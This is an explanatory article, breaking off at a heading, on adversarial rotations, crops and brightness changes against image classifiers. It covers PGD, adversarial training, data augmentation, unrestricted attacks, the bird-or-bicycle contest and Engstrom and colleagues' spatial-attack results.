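# Adversarial rotations, crops and brightness changes in image classification, and robustness through data augmentation

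## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and data augmentation

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples rather than following rules that a programmer wrote. They can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still mislabel one after a change that a person would hardly notice.

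Suppose a photograph of a fire truck goes into such a classifier and the label "fire truck" comes out. Somebody turns the photograph by a few degrees, roughly the tilt of a camera in an unsteady hand, and the same classifier now returns "school bus". Nothing inside the classifier has changed between the two runs, and anyone who looks at the turned photograph still calls it a fire truck. Only the prediction is different. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, print real pairs of this kind with the predictions beside them. Alcorn and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, give an angle for a related case: turning an object by as little as 8.02 degrees could make a network misclassify it. (They turned computer-drawn objects in three dimensions, which exposes a slightly different side of the object, so this isn't quite the same thing as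 tilting a flat photograph.)

The rotated fire truck is an adversarial example: an input, found by searching for a model's errors, that the model labels wrongly even though the correct label is clear to people. An attacker may try dozens of angles before finding one that works, so a classifier that correctly labels an image rotated by a random angle may still fail at an angle found by search.

Most research on adversarial examples has studied faint changes to individual pixel values. The standard definitions and training methods come from that work and apply to rotations, crops and brightness changes with few alterations.

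### Images, classifiers and loss

A digital image is an array of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 in total. Each is usually a whole number from 0 to 255, and many papers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. Rotating the image moves its content to other places in the array, so a large share of the numbers can change while the scene stays the same.

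A classifier is a function with adjustable parameters, written $\theta$. It takes the array $x$ and computes one score for each label. The label with the highest score is the prediction, written $\hat y(x)$. A final step, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier did on one image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label $y$:

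$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A probability of 0.9 on the correct label gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The ultimate goal is a correct prediction, but classification error on an image jumps between two values, so it can't be used to work out which way to adjust the model or the image. The loss varies smoothly enough to have a useful gradient (the direction in which it rises fastest), so both training and many attacks use it as a substitute for error.

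Training means choosing parameters that make the average loss over the $n$ training images small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

The standard training method is stochastic gradient descent. It draws a small batch of images, computes the gradient of their loss with respect to the parameters, moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Researchers then measure accuracy on separate test images, because a large network can overfit, meaning that it fits its training images closely but does poorly on new ones.

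Three datasets recur throughout the literature:

- MNIST consists of handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 × 28 pixels each.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- ImageNet, in the competition version that most papers use, has about 1.2 million training photographs from the web in 1,000 classes.

### Norm-bounded attacks

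Engstrom and colleagues define an adversarial example by two conditions: the classifier gives the altered image $x'$ a different label from the original $x$, and the two images look alike to a person. The second condition is the difficult one, since nobody has a formula for what looks alike to people. The field settled on a substitute. It treats two images as alike when the difference between them, $\delta = x' - x$, is small under some Lp norm, which is a way of measuring the length of a list of numbers. Two norms cover most of the work:

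$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

The L∞ norm of $\delta$ is the largest change to any single value in the array. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, so limiting it allows a large change to a few values or a small change to many. A norm-bounded attack can use any $\delta$ whose norm is at most a fixed limit $\varepsilon$.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, fixes the budgets that have become customary. For CIFAR-10 these are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2, which is about 128/255; for ImageNet the L∞ budget is 4/255. The CIFAR-10 L∞ budget allows every red, green and blue value to move by up to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The L2 budget allows a single value to move by about 128 steps, or all 3,072 values to move by a little over 2 steps each. Neither set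 of allowed images contains the other, since changing every value by 8 steps gives an L2 length of about 1.74, which exceeds the L2 budget, and changing one value by 128 steps exceeds the L∞ budget.

The pixel budgets are small so that every image within them keeps its true label. But images can look alike and still be far apart in pixel values, as Engstrom and colleagues point out. If a sharp edge between black and white moves by one pixel, the values along it change by the full 255 steps. The rotated fire truck is therefore an unrestricted adversarial example, which need not lie within any set pixel distance of an original image.

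### Projected gradient descent

Researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters. To find a harmful $\delta$ within the budget, the attacker can then compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image instead of the parameters. This gradient indicates how to change each pixel value slightly to increase the loss. An attack that uses it is called a first-order attack.

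The standard one is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name comes from describing the attack as descent on the negative loss; on the loss itself it climbs.) In the L∞ case it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
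4. If any value is now more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, bring it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained on CIFAR-10 using seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, both on the 0-to-255 scale. Four steps can reach the edge of the budget from the original image, and the other three let the attack move around inside it.

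An attack such as PGD can fail to find a harmful perturbation even when one exists. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues stress. Computing the exact value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which in practice puts it out of reach for large cases. Their benchmark therefore runs four different attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

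### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one expression. Let $S$ be the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. The goal is then

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the worst allowed change to this image. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing parameters for which even that worst change does little harm. Min-max problems of this type are much older than neural networks, and Mądry and colleagues trace them to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on them from the 1930s.

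In adversarial training, the training program runs PGD on every image in a batch against the current parameters, replaces the images with the perturbed ones, keeps the correct labels, and takes an ordinary training step. It reruns the attack for each batch because a perturbation that fooled earlier parameters may not fool the current ones. With a seven-step attack, each update needs seven gradient computations on top of its own, so training takes about eight times as much computation.

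Danskin's theorem implies that training on the worst-case images lowers the min-max objective if the loss is continuously differentiable and the inner maximum is found exactly. Neither condition holds for a real network under PGD, and Mądry and colleagues rely on experiments instead. The formulation is appealing because, if the inner problem were solved, a small worst-case loss on an image would guarantee that no allowed perturbation seriously harms its classification. An approximate search weakens this guarantee because it can miss harmful perturbations.

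The expression does not require $S$ to be a set of small pixel changes. Mądry and colleagues used the L∞ version in their experiments and suggested richer notions of similarity as a direction for later work. Engstrom and colleagues instead maximise the loss over a rotation angle and two shifts.

### Data augmentation

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, with the original labels. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, date the idea back at least to 1992, when Henry Baird built a generator of artificially degraded images. Researchers reported adversarial examples in deep networks about two decades later, so augmentation was not developed as a defence against them.

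*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network that made deep learning dominant in computer vision, and how data augmentation reduced its overfitting. The network had 60 million parameters, too many to learn from 1.2 million photographs without overfitting. Shifting or mirroring an existing photograph is much cheaper than buying a new labelled one, and the copy needs no new label. The three researchers cut random 224 × 224 patches out of 256 × 256 images and mirrored them left to right, which by their count made the training set 2,048 times larger, though many of the copies were very similar. They also varied the strength of the colours at random, because an object remains the same object under different light. They called such transformations the easiest and most common way to reduce overfitting, so the practice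 was already routine in 2012.

Data augmentation has remained standard practice. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained the widely used residual networks of *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* on ImageNet with random crops, mirror images and colour changes. For CIFAR-10, the usual recipe, which *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) calls classical, adds a border of four black pixels on every side and crops a 32 × 32 window from the result. The window has 81 possible positions, which shift the image by up to four pixels in each direction, and mirroring doubles the number of variants. Papers on quite different subjects use the same recipe, such as *Biologically inspired deep residual networks for computer vision applications* (2022), which leaves the test images unaltered, as is normal. A "standard" classifier in this literature has therefore usually been trained on small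 random shifts, but not on rotations.

Augmentation depends on somebody's judgement about which changes preserve the label. As Chen and colleagues write, "a slightly translated cat is still a cat". Turning a handwritten 6 upside down, however, makes it a 9. Chen and colleagues show that averaging over transformations makes what a model learns depend less on its particular training sample. They also show that it introduces a bias when the transformed images don't quite follow the distribution of the real ones, so augmentation can hurt.

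### Clean, average-case and worst-case accuracy

Write $T$ for the attack space, the set of transformations that the attacker may choose from, for example all rotations up to 30 degrees either way. Write $t(x)$ for the image after transformation $t$, and $Q$ for a probability distribution over $T$, usually one that makes all angles equally likely. Two different losses for the same image follow:

$$L_{\text{avg}}(\theta, x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\big[L(\theta, t(x), y)\big]$$

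$$L_{\text{worst}}(\theta, x, y) = \max_{t \in T} L(\theta, t(x), y)$$

Random augmentation minimises the average-case loss $L_{\text{avg}}$. Chen and colleagues show that drawing one random transformation per image at each training step gives, on average, the gradient of $L_{\text{avg}}$. Adversarial training aims to minimise the worst-case loss, which can be much larger. If an image has a loss of 5 at one angle in a hundred and almost none at the others, its average-case loss is about 0.05 and its worst-case loss is 5, so random augmentation gives very little weight to the one bad angle.

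The same distinction applies when researchers measure accuracy, with clean accuracy as the ordinary starting point:

| Quantity | Formula | What one image contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat y(x_i) = y_i]$ | 1 if the prediction on the unaltered image is right, otherwise 0 |
| Average-case accuracy | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Pr_{t \sim Q}[\hat y(t(x_i)) = y_i]$ | The probability of a right prediction under a random transformation |
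| Worst-case accuracy | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}[\hat y(t(x_i)) = y_i]$ | 1 only if the prediction is right under every transformation |

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false.

Average-case accuracy alone doesn't show how well a classifier would withstand an attacker who can choose the angle of rotation. Suppose two classifiers are tested on 100 photographs, each rotated to 100 angles. The first misclassifies every photograph at exactly one angle. The second misclassifies one photograph at every angle and makes no other errors. Both have an average-case accuracy of 99%, but their worst-case accuracy, which counts a photograph as correct only if the classifier is right at every angle, is 0% for the first and 99% for the second.

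Worst-case accuracy can't exceed average-case accuracy over the same attack space, or clean accuracy if the space includes the unchanged image. Average-case accuracy can be higher or lower than clean accuracy. A random sample of angles may overestimate or underestimate average-case accuracy, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows. A search for the worst angle can only overestimate worst-case accuracy, because it may miss angles that cause errors. Widening the attack space can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it, so results from two papers are comparable only if the allowed transformations were the same and the searches were about equally thorough.

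## How unrestricted attacks differ from norm-bounded ones

In a norm-bounded attack, the attacker may use any image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. Unrestricted attacks drop this limit, so researchers need another rule for which images are allowed, and they have chosen different ones.

### Definitions

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) defines attacks without reference to an original image. An attacker may submit any image whose label is unambiguous to people, and succeeds if the model confidently gives it the wrong label. The image can be a rotated photograph, a new photograph or a realistic computer rendering. The model's confidence matters because it may abstain, or decline to choose a label, and abstaining doesn't count as a mistake.

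Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, found the usual descriptions imprecise and wrote a stricter one. They start from an original image $x$ that has exactly one correct label and that the model classifies correctly. The attacker turns it into $x'$ by some transformation that no Lp limit on pixel values defines. Then $x'$ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

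1. The label that people most often give to $x'$ is the same as for $x$ (semantic preservation).
2. The model gives $x'$ a different label from the one people give it (attack success).
3. On average, people rate $x'$ as looking about as unmodified as original images do (imperceptibility).

With $R_H$ for a person's rating of how modified an image looks, and $\Delta$ for a small tolerance, the third condition is

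$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\big| \le \Delta$$

Fazlija and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.2 in their study. They compare $x'$ with images from the same source, so an altered ImageNet photograph may look as grainy or badly lit as ImageNet photographs often do. Their assumptions about $x$ prevent an attacker from claiming success by returning an image that the model already misclassified, or by making the model name a second object that is in the picture.

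The two definitions differ on whether people may notice the change. Suppose someone rotates a photograph of a fire truck by 30 degrees, leaving black triangles in the corners. Anyone can still recognize the truck, so if the model confidently labels it "school bus", the attack succeeds under the definition of Brown and colleagues. But anyone can also see that the picture has been rotated, so it would probably fail the third condition of Fazlija and colleagues. A rotation of two degrees might satisfy both definitions, since the raters judge each image without the original beside it.

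Which definition fits depends on who else is looking. If a person inspects the images as well as the model, a visible alteration may give the attacker away. If only the model sees them, it makes no difference. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, take the broader view that any input which fools the classifier without confusing people is a potential security threat. They put it in set notation, with $\mathcal{O}$ for the images that look realistic to people, $o(x)$ for the label people give and $f(x)$ for the model's label:

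$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

Norm-bounded adversarial examples are the members of this set that also lie within $\varepsilon$ of a correctly classified test image with the same true label, so under this definition they are a special case of unrestricted ones. Other researchers treat the two as separate categories. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) calls norm-bounded attacks "restricted" and lists rotations, translations and deformations as "unrestricted". Under either definition, "unrestricted" is a little misleading for rotations, because an attacker who may turn an image by up to 30 degrees is still restricted in angle, though not in pixel distance.

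The broader definition covers a wide range of attacks. Light transformations are among the mildest, changing a real photograph in a few familiar ways. More drastic attacks recolour chosen parts of a picture, such as a background wall, or replace an object's texture. In the most extreme attacks, the attacker generates the image. Song and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to turn random noise into images while another learns to tell those images from real ones. They then searched for noise that produced an image the target classifier would mislabel. They used one penalty to keep the search near a random starting point, so that the results varied, and another to keep the image in its intended class according to a separate classifier. They report success rates of 84.2% to 91.1% against adversarially trained classifiers for handwritten digits, house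 numbers and faces. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, rebuild a photograph with a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. They run the photograph 20 of 50 steps towards noise, alter the coarse structure of the model's compressed representation, and let the model remove the noise again. They built these images against one known classifier and tested them on others, which mislabelled 43.0% to 65.0% of them on average, depending on the known classifier, compared with 10.6% of the unaltered photographs. Pan and colleagues judged visual quality by automatic scores, which Fazlija and colleagues warn are poor predictors of what people see.

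### Pixel distances of everyday changes

A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, each from 0 to 1. The table compares three harmless changes to such an image with the usual limits for CIFAR-10.

| | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Customary limit | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.5 |
| Add 0.1 to every value | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Shift a smooth ramp from black to white by one pixel | 0.032 | 1.8 |
| Shift one-pixel black and white stripes by one pixel | 1 | 55.4 |

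Adding 0.1 to every value makes the picture slightly brighter. (This assumes that no value starts above 0.9; otherwise it stops at 1 and the distance is a bit smaller.) The largest single change is 0.1, about three times the L∞ limit, and the L2 length is

$$\sqrt{3072 \times 0.1^2} \approx 5.5$$

or eleven times the L2 limit.

The stripes are the extreme case. Columns of pixels alternate between black and white, so moving the pattern one pixel sideways turns every black value white and every white value black. All 3,072 values change by 1, giving an L2 distance of $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$, the largest possible between two images of this size. An all-black image and an all-white image are equally far apart, yet most people would struggle to tell which striped image was which.

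The same one-pixel shift changes a smooth ramp by only about 1/31 per value, barely over the L∞ limit, so the pixel distance of a shift depends heavily on the image. No choice of $\varepsilon$ solves this problem, because a limit large enough to allow every one-pixel shift would also allow replacing any image with any other.

Even moderately larger limits can allow visibly damaged images. Song and colleagues raised the limit for PGD on MNIST digits to 0.31, at which PGD fooled one provably robust classifier about as often as their generated digits did. People shown a PGD-altered digit beside an ordinary one picked out the altered one 92.9% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the generated digits and 50% expected from guessing.

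Brown and colleagues make a related point by counting. They consider images of 229 × 229 pixels with 256 possible values per pixel, and allow each pixel at most 32 values around each of 40,152 test images. The share of all possible images that lies inside these neighbourhoods is then at most

$$\frac{40152 \times 32^{229^2}}{256^{229^2}} \approx 10^{-47354}$$

(The paper's printed value, $10^{-4494}$, doesn't follow from its formula.) The number is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all possible images are random static that nobody would classify as anything. The stripes are better evidence because both images are ordinary patterns.

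### What changes for attackers and defenders

An attack that rotates and shifts an image has three parameters (the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts), while a pixel attack on a 32×32 color image has 3,072. Trying every combination of ten settings per parameter for the rotation and shift produces 1,000 images, which a modern computer classifies in seconds. Trying just two settings per pixel value would produce $2^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{925}$. This is why pixel attacks usually follow a gradient, while an attacker who uses rotations can try a grid of combinations and look at the model's outputs.

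The difference affects how far a test can be trusted. Some defences stop gradient-based attacks by making gradients useless, without making the model any more accurate on harmful images. Brown and colleagues wrote such a defence in a few lines of code to show how easy it is. It adds random noise to each image and outputs only 1 or 0 for each label instead of probabilities. The noise defeats the Boundary attack, which uses only the predicted label to follow the border between two labels, because the border keeps shifting slightly. The 1-or-0 outputs defeat SPSA, which estimates the gradient from small changes in the outputs. But the defence gives no protection against a brute-force search over rotations and shifts. A good score against a grid of rotations is therefore harder to fake than a good score against a pixel attack, although the grid can still miss harmful angles between its points.

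Norm-bounded attacks also save researchers from having to check the label of every altered image. Brown and Olsson (2018) point out in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that if the change to a labelled image is small enough, researchers can assume the label still holds. When an attack is limited to rotations up to a certain angle, somebody has to judge once, for a whole dataset, that those rotations don't change the correct label, but when an attack can use arbitrary images, people have to look at each one.

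Song and colleagues showed each generated digit to five paid workers, who could also say that it didn't look like any digit, and took the majority answer. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority answer matched the official label 99.6% of the time. On generated images that were meant to be 1s but that a classifier had labelled as something else, the majority answer was 1 in only 48.3% of cases for one classifier and 57.3% for another. Without human judges, roughly half of these images would have been counted as classifier errors even though they weren't clearly 1s.

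Finally, some defences against norm-bounded attacks are certified, meaning that they come with a mathematical guarantee for each image that no change within $\varepsilon$ alters a correct prediction. These guarantees don't cover unrestricted attacks. Song and colleagues attacked a certified defence by Kolter and Wong, which guaranteed that no attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ could succeed on more than 5.8% of MNIST images. They generated thousands of digits that it got wrong, and the workers confirmed the intended label for 88.8% of them. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since the researchers generated only digits that the classifier mislabelled. Song and colleagues note that the guarantee still holds, because their digits don't have to lie within 0.1 of any test image.

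A proof of robustness has to cover an exactly specified set of images. All changes to a picture within a given norm bound form such a set, and so do all rotations of it by up to 30 degrees, so guarantees may also be possible for mild transformations. But nobody can exactly specify the set of all pictures that people would call a seven, so a defender against unrestricted attacks can report at most that nobody has broken the model yet.

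### When the transformation changes the label

All of this assumes that the transformation preserves the true label, but a wide enough attack space includes transformations that don't. A classifier that labels an upside-down 6 as "9" is correct. If a photograph shows a fire truck in front of a house, a tight crop may leave only the house, and "house" is then a better label than "fire truck". Strong enough darkening turns the whole image black, which leaves nothing to classify.

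The safe range depends on both the transformation and the classes. No rotation turns a bird into a bicycle, so any angle is safe in a dataset with only those two classes. But not every angle is safe for digits, because rotating a 6 by 180 degrees makes it look like a 9.

Transformations that change an image's correct label distort worst-case accuracy much more than average-case accuracy. If a particular 6 looks like a 9 at one of 100 tested angles, a classifier that sensibly answers "9" at that angle is marked wrong. The image then loses a hundredth of its credit in average-case accuracy but all of it in worst-case accuracy. A search for the highest loss is likely to find that angle, so a slightly too wide attack space can make a good classifier look very fragile.

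Human judges reduce the problem but don't remove it, because people disagree about borderline images. Song and colleagues accepted a majority vote of five judges, while Brown and colleagues required unanimity and added further rules. The bird or bicycle must fill at least half of the image, be completely unobstructed and lie entirely inside the frame. These rules leave few doubtful labels, but they also exclude many crops and shifts in which people would easily recognize the object. For example, a shift that pushes the tip of a bird's tail out of the frame makes the image invalid, even though it still clearly shows a bird.

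### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues wrote these rules for a contest that Google announced on 13 September 2018. Five of the six organisers worked at Google and the sixth, Paul Christiano, at OpenAI. The goal was a classifier that never makes a confident mistake. The organisers kept the task easy by choosing two classes that people never confuse and that ordinary machine learning separates perfectly on normal photographs. They took the images from OpenImages, a public collection of labelled photographs, and discarded any on which their human judges disagreed.

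A defender's model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and it could abstain on every image an attacker sent. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the organisers required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images.

Attackers would have full access to the model, including its code and trained parameters, and could submit up to ten images a day. They could photograph birds, render them with 3D software, combine pictures in an editor or use a generative model. At least three people would then judge each image, and it would be rejected if any of them had doubts. The model would count as broken if it answered "bicycle" for even one image that all the judges labeled "bird".

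A defence could compete for the main prize only after a review board or the defending team had "staked" it by offering a small sum to whoever broke it first. The organisers planned to publish the attacks every week, and the first staked defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize pool. Before paying out, the board would recheck every image that the judges had rejected, in case a valid attack was among them. The organisers would decide the size of the pool later.

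Before any of this they ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks:

- 1,000 images altered by SPSA within an L∞ limit;
- 1,000 images rotated and shifted by the spatial attack of Engstrom and colleagues, a grid search;
- 100 images altered by the Boundary attack, with L2 as the measure of distance.

The organisers expected many entries to beat these particular attacks without being robust in general. They saw the warm-up mainly as a test of their infrastructure and of whether the task was solvable at all.

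The scoreboard on the contest's project page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists accuracies at 80% coverage. Coverage is the share of images that a model classifies, so each model could leave out the 20% on which its confidence was lowest. This makes the spatial column more lenient than worst-case accuracy, which counts every image.

| Bird-or-bicycle entry | Date | Clean | Common corruptions | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
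|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on the contest's data (Google Brain) | October 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| ResNet trained on ImageNet (Google Brain) | September 2018 | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 (Zhang and Li) | January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN (Qin and Uesato) | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

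The ordinary residual network in the second row, trained on ImageNet with no defence, kept 92.2% accuracy under the spatial attack but only 1.6% under SPSA. Whatever it had learned about rotated and shifted objects gave it essentially no protection against changes to individual pixels. The network in the first row was just as vulnerable to pixel attacks and did far worse under the spatial one. The second network's larger and more varied training set is the obvious explanation for that gap, but the comparison isn't controlled, because the two networks also ran on different software and the scoreboard doesn't show whether their augmentation matched. The 92.2% was also measured on birds against bicycles with a fifth of the images left out, so it is weak evidence of accuracy with 1,000 classes and no abstaining.

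A second scoreboard, for two classes of MNIST digits, shows the reverse pattern. Google Brain trained a small network against pixel changes, using the method of Mądry and colleagues. It scored 19.6% under SPSA and 0% under the spatial attack. The same kind of network without adversarial training scored 0% under both.

Both of the later entries came from researchers who specialised in pixel attacks. Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the network's predictions differ between an image and its worst neighbour within the norm limit. According to *Unrestricted Adversarial Challenge*, the notes published with the winning code, Qin and Uesato took a network pretrained on ImageNet with a "local linearity regularizer" and then trained it adversarially on the contest's images. The regularizer penalises departures from linearity in the loss around each training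 image, which makes it harder for a network to look robust just because its gradients are misleading.

A score of 100% on every attack still falls well short of what the organisers wanted. At 80% coverage, the spatial result rests on about 800 answers, and zero errors in 800 is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.4%. More importantly, defenders knew the attacks in advance, and the attacker couldn't respond to the defence.

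The full contest was supposed to supply that response, but it almost certainly never opened. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, an indexed copy of the project page, includes an April 2020 note from the organisers saying that they were verifying Qin and Uesato's claim to have solved the warm-up and preparing to launch the full version. The code was last changed on 17 September 2020, a date still given in Good First Issue's *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a directory entry updated in December 2025. A running contest would have produced staked defences and weekly batches of attacks, but the scoreboard has only warm-up entries. So this contest never exposed the 100% entry to attackers who could choose their own images.

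### The 2021 ImageNet competition

A later competition did reach its final stage, but it tested only attacks. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) reports that about a hundred teams made 3,007 submissions on an Alibaba platform, altering ImageNet photographs so that the organisers' classifiers would mislabel them. In the first two stages, a program scored the results by success rate and two measures of visual quality. In the final stage, which used 5,000 images the teams hadn't seen, five people voted on whether each successful image still showed the same thing and rated its quality.

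The winning team used an L∞ attack, even though the rules allowed large, visible changes of any kind. For each photograph, it tried limits on pixel change from 4 to 64 on the 0-to-255 scale and stopped at the smallest one that fooled a separate group of test classifiers. The team reasoned that because nobody has a precise formula for what people perceive, making the smallest sufficient pixel change is a sensible way to preserve both the label and the image quality. By the team's own calculation, its successful images earned an average quality rating of only 2.85 out of 5, against 2.3 for the runner-up.

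## Attacks by rotation and translation

### The smallest transformation that fools a classifier

Engstrom and colleagues credit Fawzi and Frossard's *Manitest* (2015) with first observing that small rotations and shifts fool neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, *Manitest* looks for the smallest transformation that changes the predicted label, without fixing an attack space in advance. It uses the size of that transformation to score how well the classifier tolerates such changes.

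Size needs a definition here, since nobody can add degrees to pixels. The L2 distance between the original and the transformed image doesn't work well either. Once a thin bar has moved so far that it no longer overlaps its old position, the L2 distance stops growing, so a short shift counts the same as a long shift combined with a large turn. Fawzi and Frossard instead transform the image in many tiny steps, add up the L2 changes along the way, and take the shortest such route, called a geodesic. Write $d(t)$ for the length of the shortest route from the unaltered image to $t(x)$. The score for one image is then

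$$\Delta(x) = \min_{t} \frac{d(t)}{\|x\|_2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat y(t(x)) \neq \hat y(x)$$

A score of 1.5 means that the path to the nearest error is 1.5 times the image's L2 length. Their program finds this path by searching a grid of transformations in order of distance from the unaltered image, stopping at the first one that changes the label. The grid was fairly coarse, with steps of half a pixel for shifts and 9 degrees for rotations.

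On MNIST, a small convolutional network (which applies the same filters across the image) had a test error of 0.7%, and a classifier built on hand-designed "scattering" features had 0.8%. Their average scores for shifts were 1.7 and 2.1, so classifiers with similar accuracy can differ in how far a digit has to move before they misclassify it. Scores on CIFAR-10 were generally much lower. The smallest combination of shift, rotation and rescaling that fooled a three-layer network on a photograph with an average score was hardly visible.

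Scores like these are useful for ranking classifiers, but they don't translate easily into a number of errors.

### A fixed range of rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues fixed the range of transformations in advance and counted the images that fail somewhere inside it. Write $\theta$ for the angle, and $\delta u$ and $\delta v$ for the horizontal and vertical shifts. With positions measured from the centre of the image, the content at $(u, v)$ moves to $(u', v')$, where

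$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

The sine and cosine terms rotate the point about the centre, and the added $\delta u$ and $\delta v$ shift it. A point 10 pixels to the right of the centre, rotated by 30 degrees and then shifted 3 pixels along the first axis, ends up at about (11.66, 5).

That position falls between pixels, as most do after a rotation. In practice, a program works backwards from each pixel of the new image to its position in the original, then takes a weighted average of the four pixels around that position. This is called bilinear interpolation, and nearer pixels get more weight. If the position is (10.3, 7.6), the pixel at (10, 8) gets a weight of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, the one at (11, 7) gets 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the other two get 0.28 and 0.18. Small changes in the angle or the shifts change these weights smoothly,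 so an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to all three parameters.

The attack space allows rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of roughly 10% of the image size in each direction. That means 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for ImageNet photographs of 299 × 299 pixels (strictly, 8%). Black fills any part of the frame that the moved picture leaves empty. Engstrom and colleagues searched this space in three ways:

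- **Grid search** tries 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles in every combination, which makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 versions of each image. The angles are 2 degrees apart. The shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on the small images and 12 on ImageNet.
- **Worst-of-10** draws ten random combinations and keeps the one with the highest loss.
- **The first-order attack** starts at a random combination and takes 200 steps of projected gradient descent on the three parameters, each step being 1% of the allowed range.

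Only the first-order attack needs access to the model's internals. Anyone who can submit images and read the outputs can run the other two.

### Results on standard classifiers

The networks were a small convolutional one for MNIST and residual ones for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all trained in the usual way. The table gives their accuracy under each attack.

| Dataset | Unaltered | One random transformation | First-order | Worst-of-10 | Grid search |
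|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

The MNIST row has the widest gap between average and worst case. A random rotation and shift lowers the network's accuracy by about five points, but for nearly three quarters of the digits, the grid contains a combination that the network gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, even random transformations reduce accuracy substantially, and almost every image is misclassified under at least one combination in the grid. The ImageNet network loses the smallest share of its accuracy under the grid, partly because its ordinary training includes random cropping. A version trained without random cropping was only 16.5% accurate under the grid.

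Rotation lowers accuracy more than translation does. Grid search over shifts alone reduced accuracy to 89.8% on MNIST, 66.2% on CIFAR-10 and 60.4% on ImageNet, while grid search over rotations alone reduced it to 71.0%, 24.7% and 45.0%. On MNIST, at most 39% of the digits can fail under shifts alone or rotations alone (10.2% plus 29.0%), but 74% fail when the attacker can combine the two. At least 35% of the digits therefore fail only under a combination, and a test that tries each transformation separately would miss these failures.

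### How many tries an attacker needs

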